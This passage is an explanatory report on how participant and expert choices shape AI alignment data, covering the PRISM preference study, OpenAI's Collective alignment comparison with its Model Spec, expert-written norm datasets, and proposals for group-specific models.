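Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of judges matters by letting a random group of participants pick its favourite model and then measuring how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that others disliked. In the American sample, groups of only men tended to produce a worse result for the population than groups drawn from everyone. A group of 100 white participants seemed to produce a slightly better average result than a representative group of 100, but it left non-white participants worse off. InstructGPT's training is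 meant to raise an average over prompts, which can hide a loss to a minority in the same way.

No single model satisfied most people. In the American sample, even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the models shown, compared with about 25% if all four had been equally good.

These experiments compared finished models and did not train new ones, so they don't show how training on PRISM's prompts would affect a model. The participants were English-speaking online workers, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Two thirds of the planned conversations were about values or controversies such as abortion, far more than in an ordinary mix of requests, so a model trained only on PRISM would get very little practice at everyday tasks such as writing a cover letter.

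But a developer could mix the two kinds of data. If PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts were added to InstructGPT's PPO set, they would make up about a fifth of the total, and questions about values or controversies would make up at least an eighth. Paying PRISM's participants also cost little, about £16,000 at £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes each, not counting the recruitment site's fees or the researchers' time.

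OpenAI tried a different approach in *Collective alignment* (2025), for which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries judged how its models should behave. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices, in their native language if they wished. The prompts were about subjects where people might reasonably disagree. OpenAI wrote and selected them itself, and it lists the influence of that choice among the study's limitations.

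OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, instead of training on the rankings directly. It had a version of GPT-5 rank the same responses according to the document, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may be too high because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 on human preference data, which could have influenced how it interpreted the document.

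OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and, after an internal review, adopted some and postponed or rejected others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The public had a say, but OpenAI chose the questions and made the decisions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism in which OpenAI is still investing.

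Researchers can also choose people for their expertise. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts in a particular set of norms wrote prompts, compared several models' responses and labeled each one great, acceptable or unacceptable. They could also write a better answer. As in PRISM, the same people wrote the prompts and judged the responses, but these experts were looking for prompts on which the models did badly. A rare question could therefore get into the data because the models failed at it, even if no customer had asked it. A drawback is that someone has to decide which norms matter and who counts as an expert in them.

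Ouyang and colleagues also suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, so that each group can use the model it endorses. PRISM's 45% result makes this attractive, since no single model would have pleased most of the participants. But Ouyang and colleagues warn that such models could still affect people outside the group that chose them. For example, the game's players would get messages from whichever model the company preferred.
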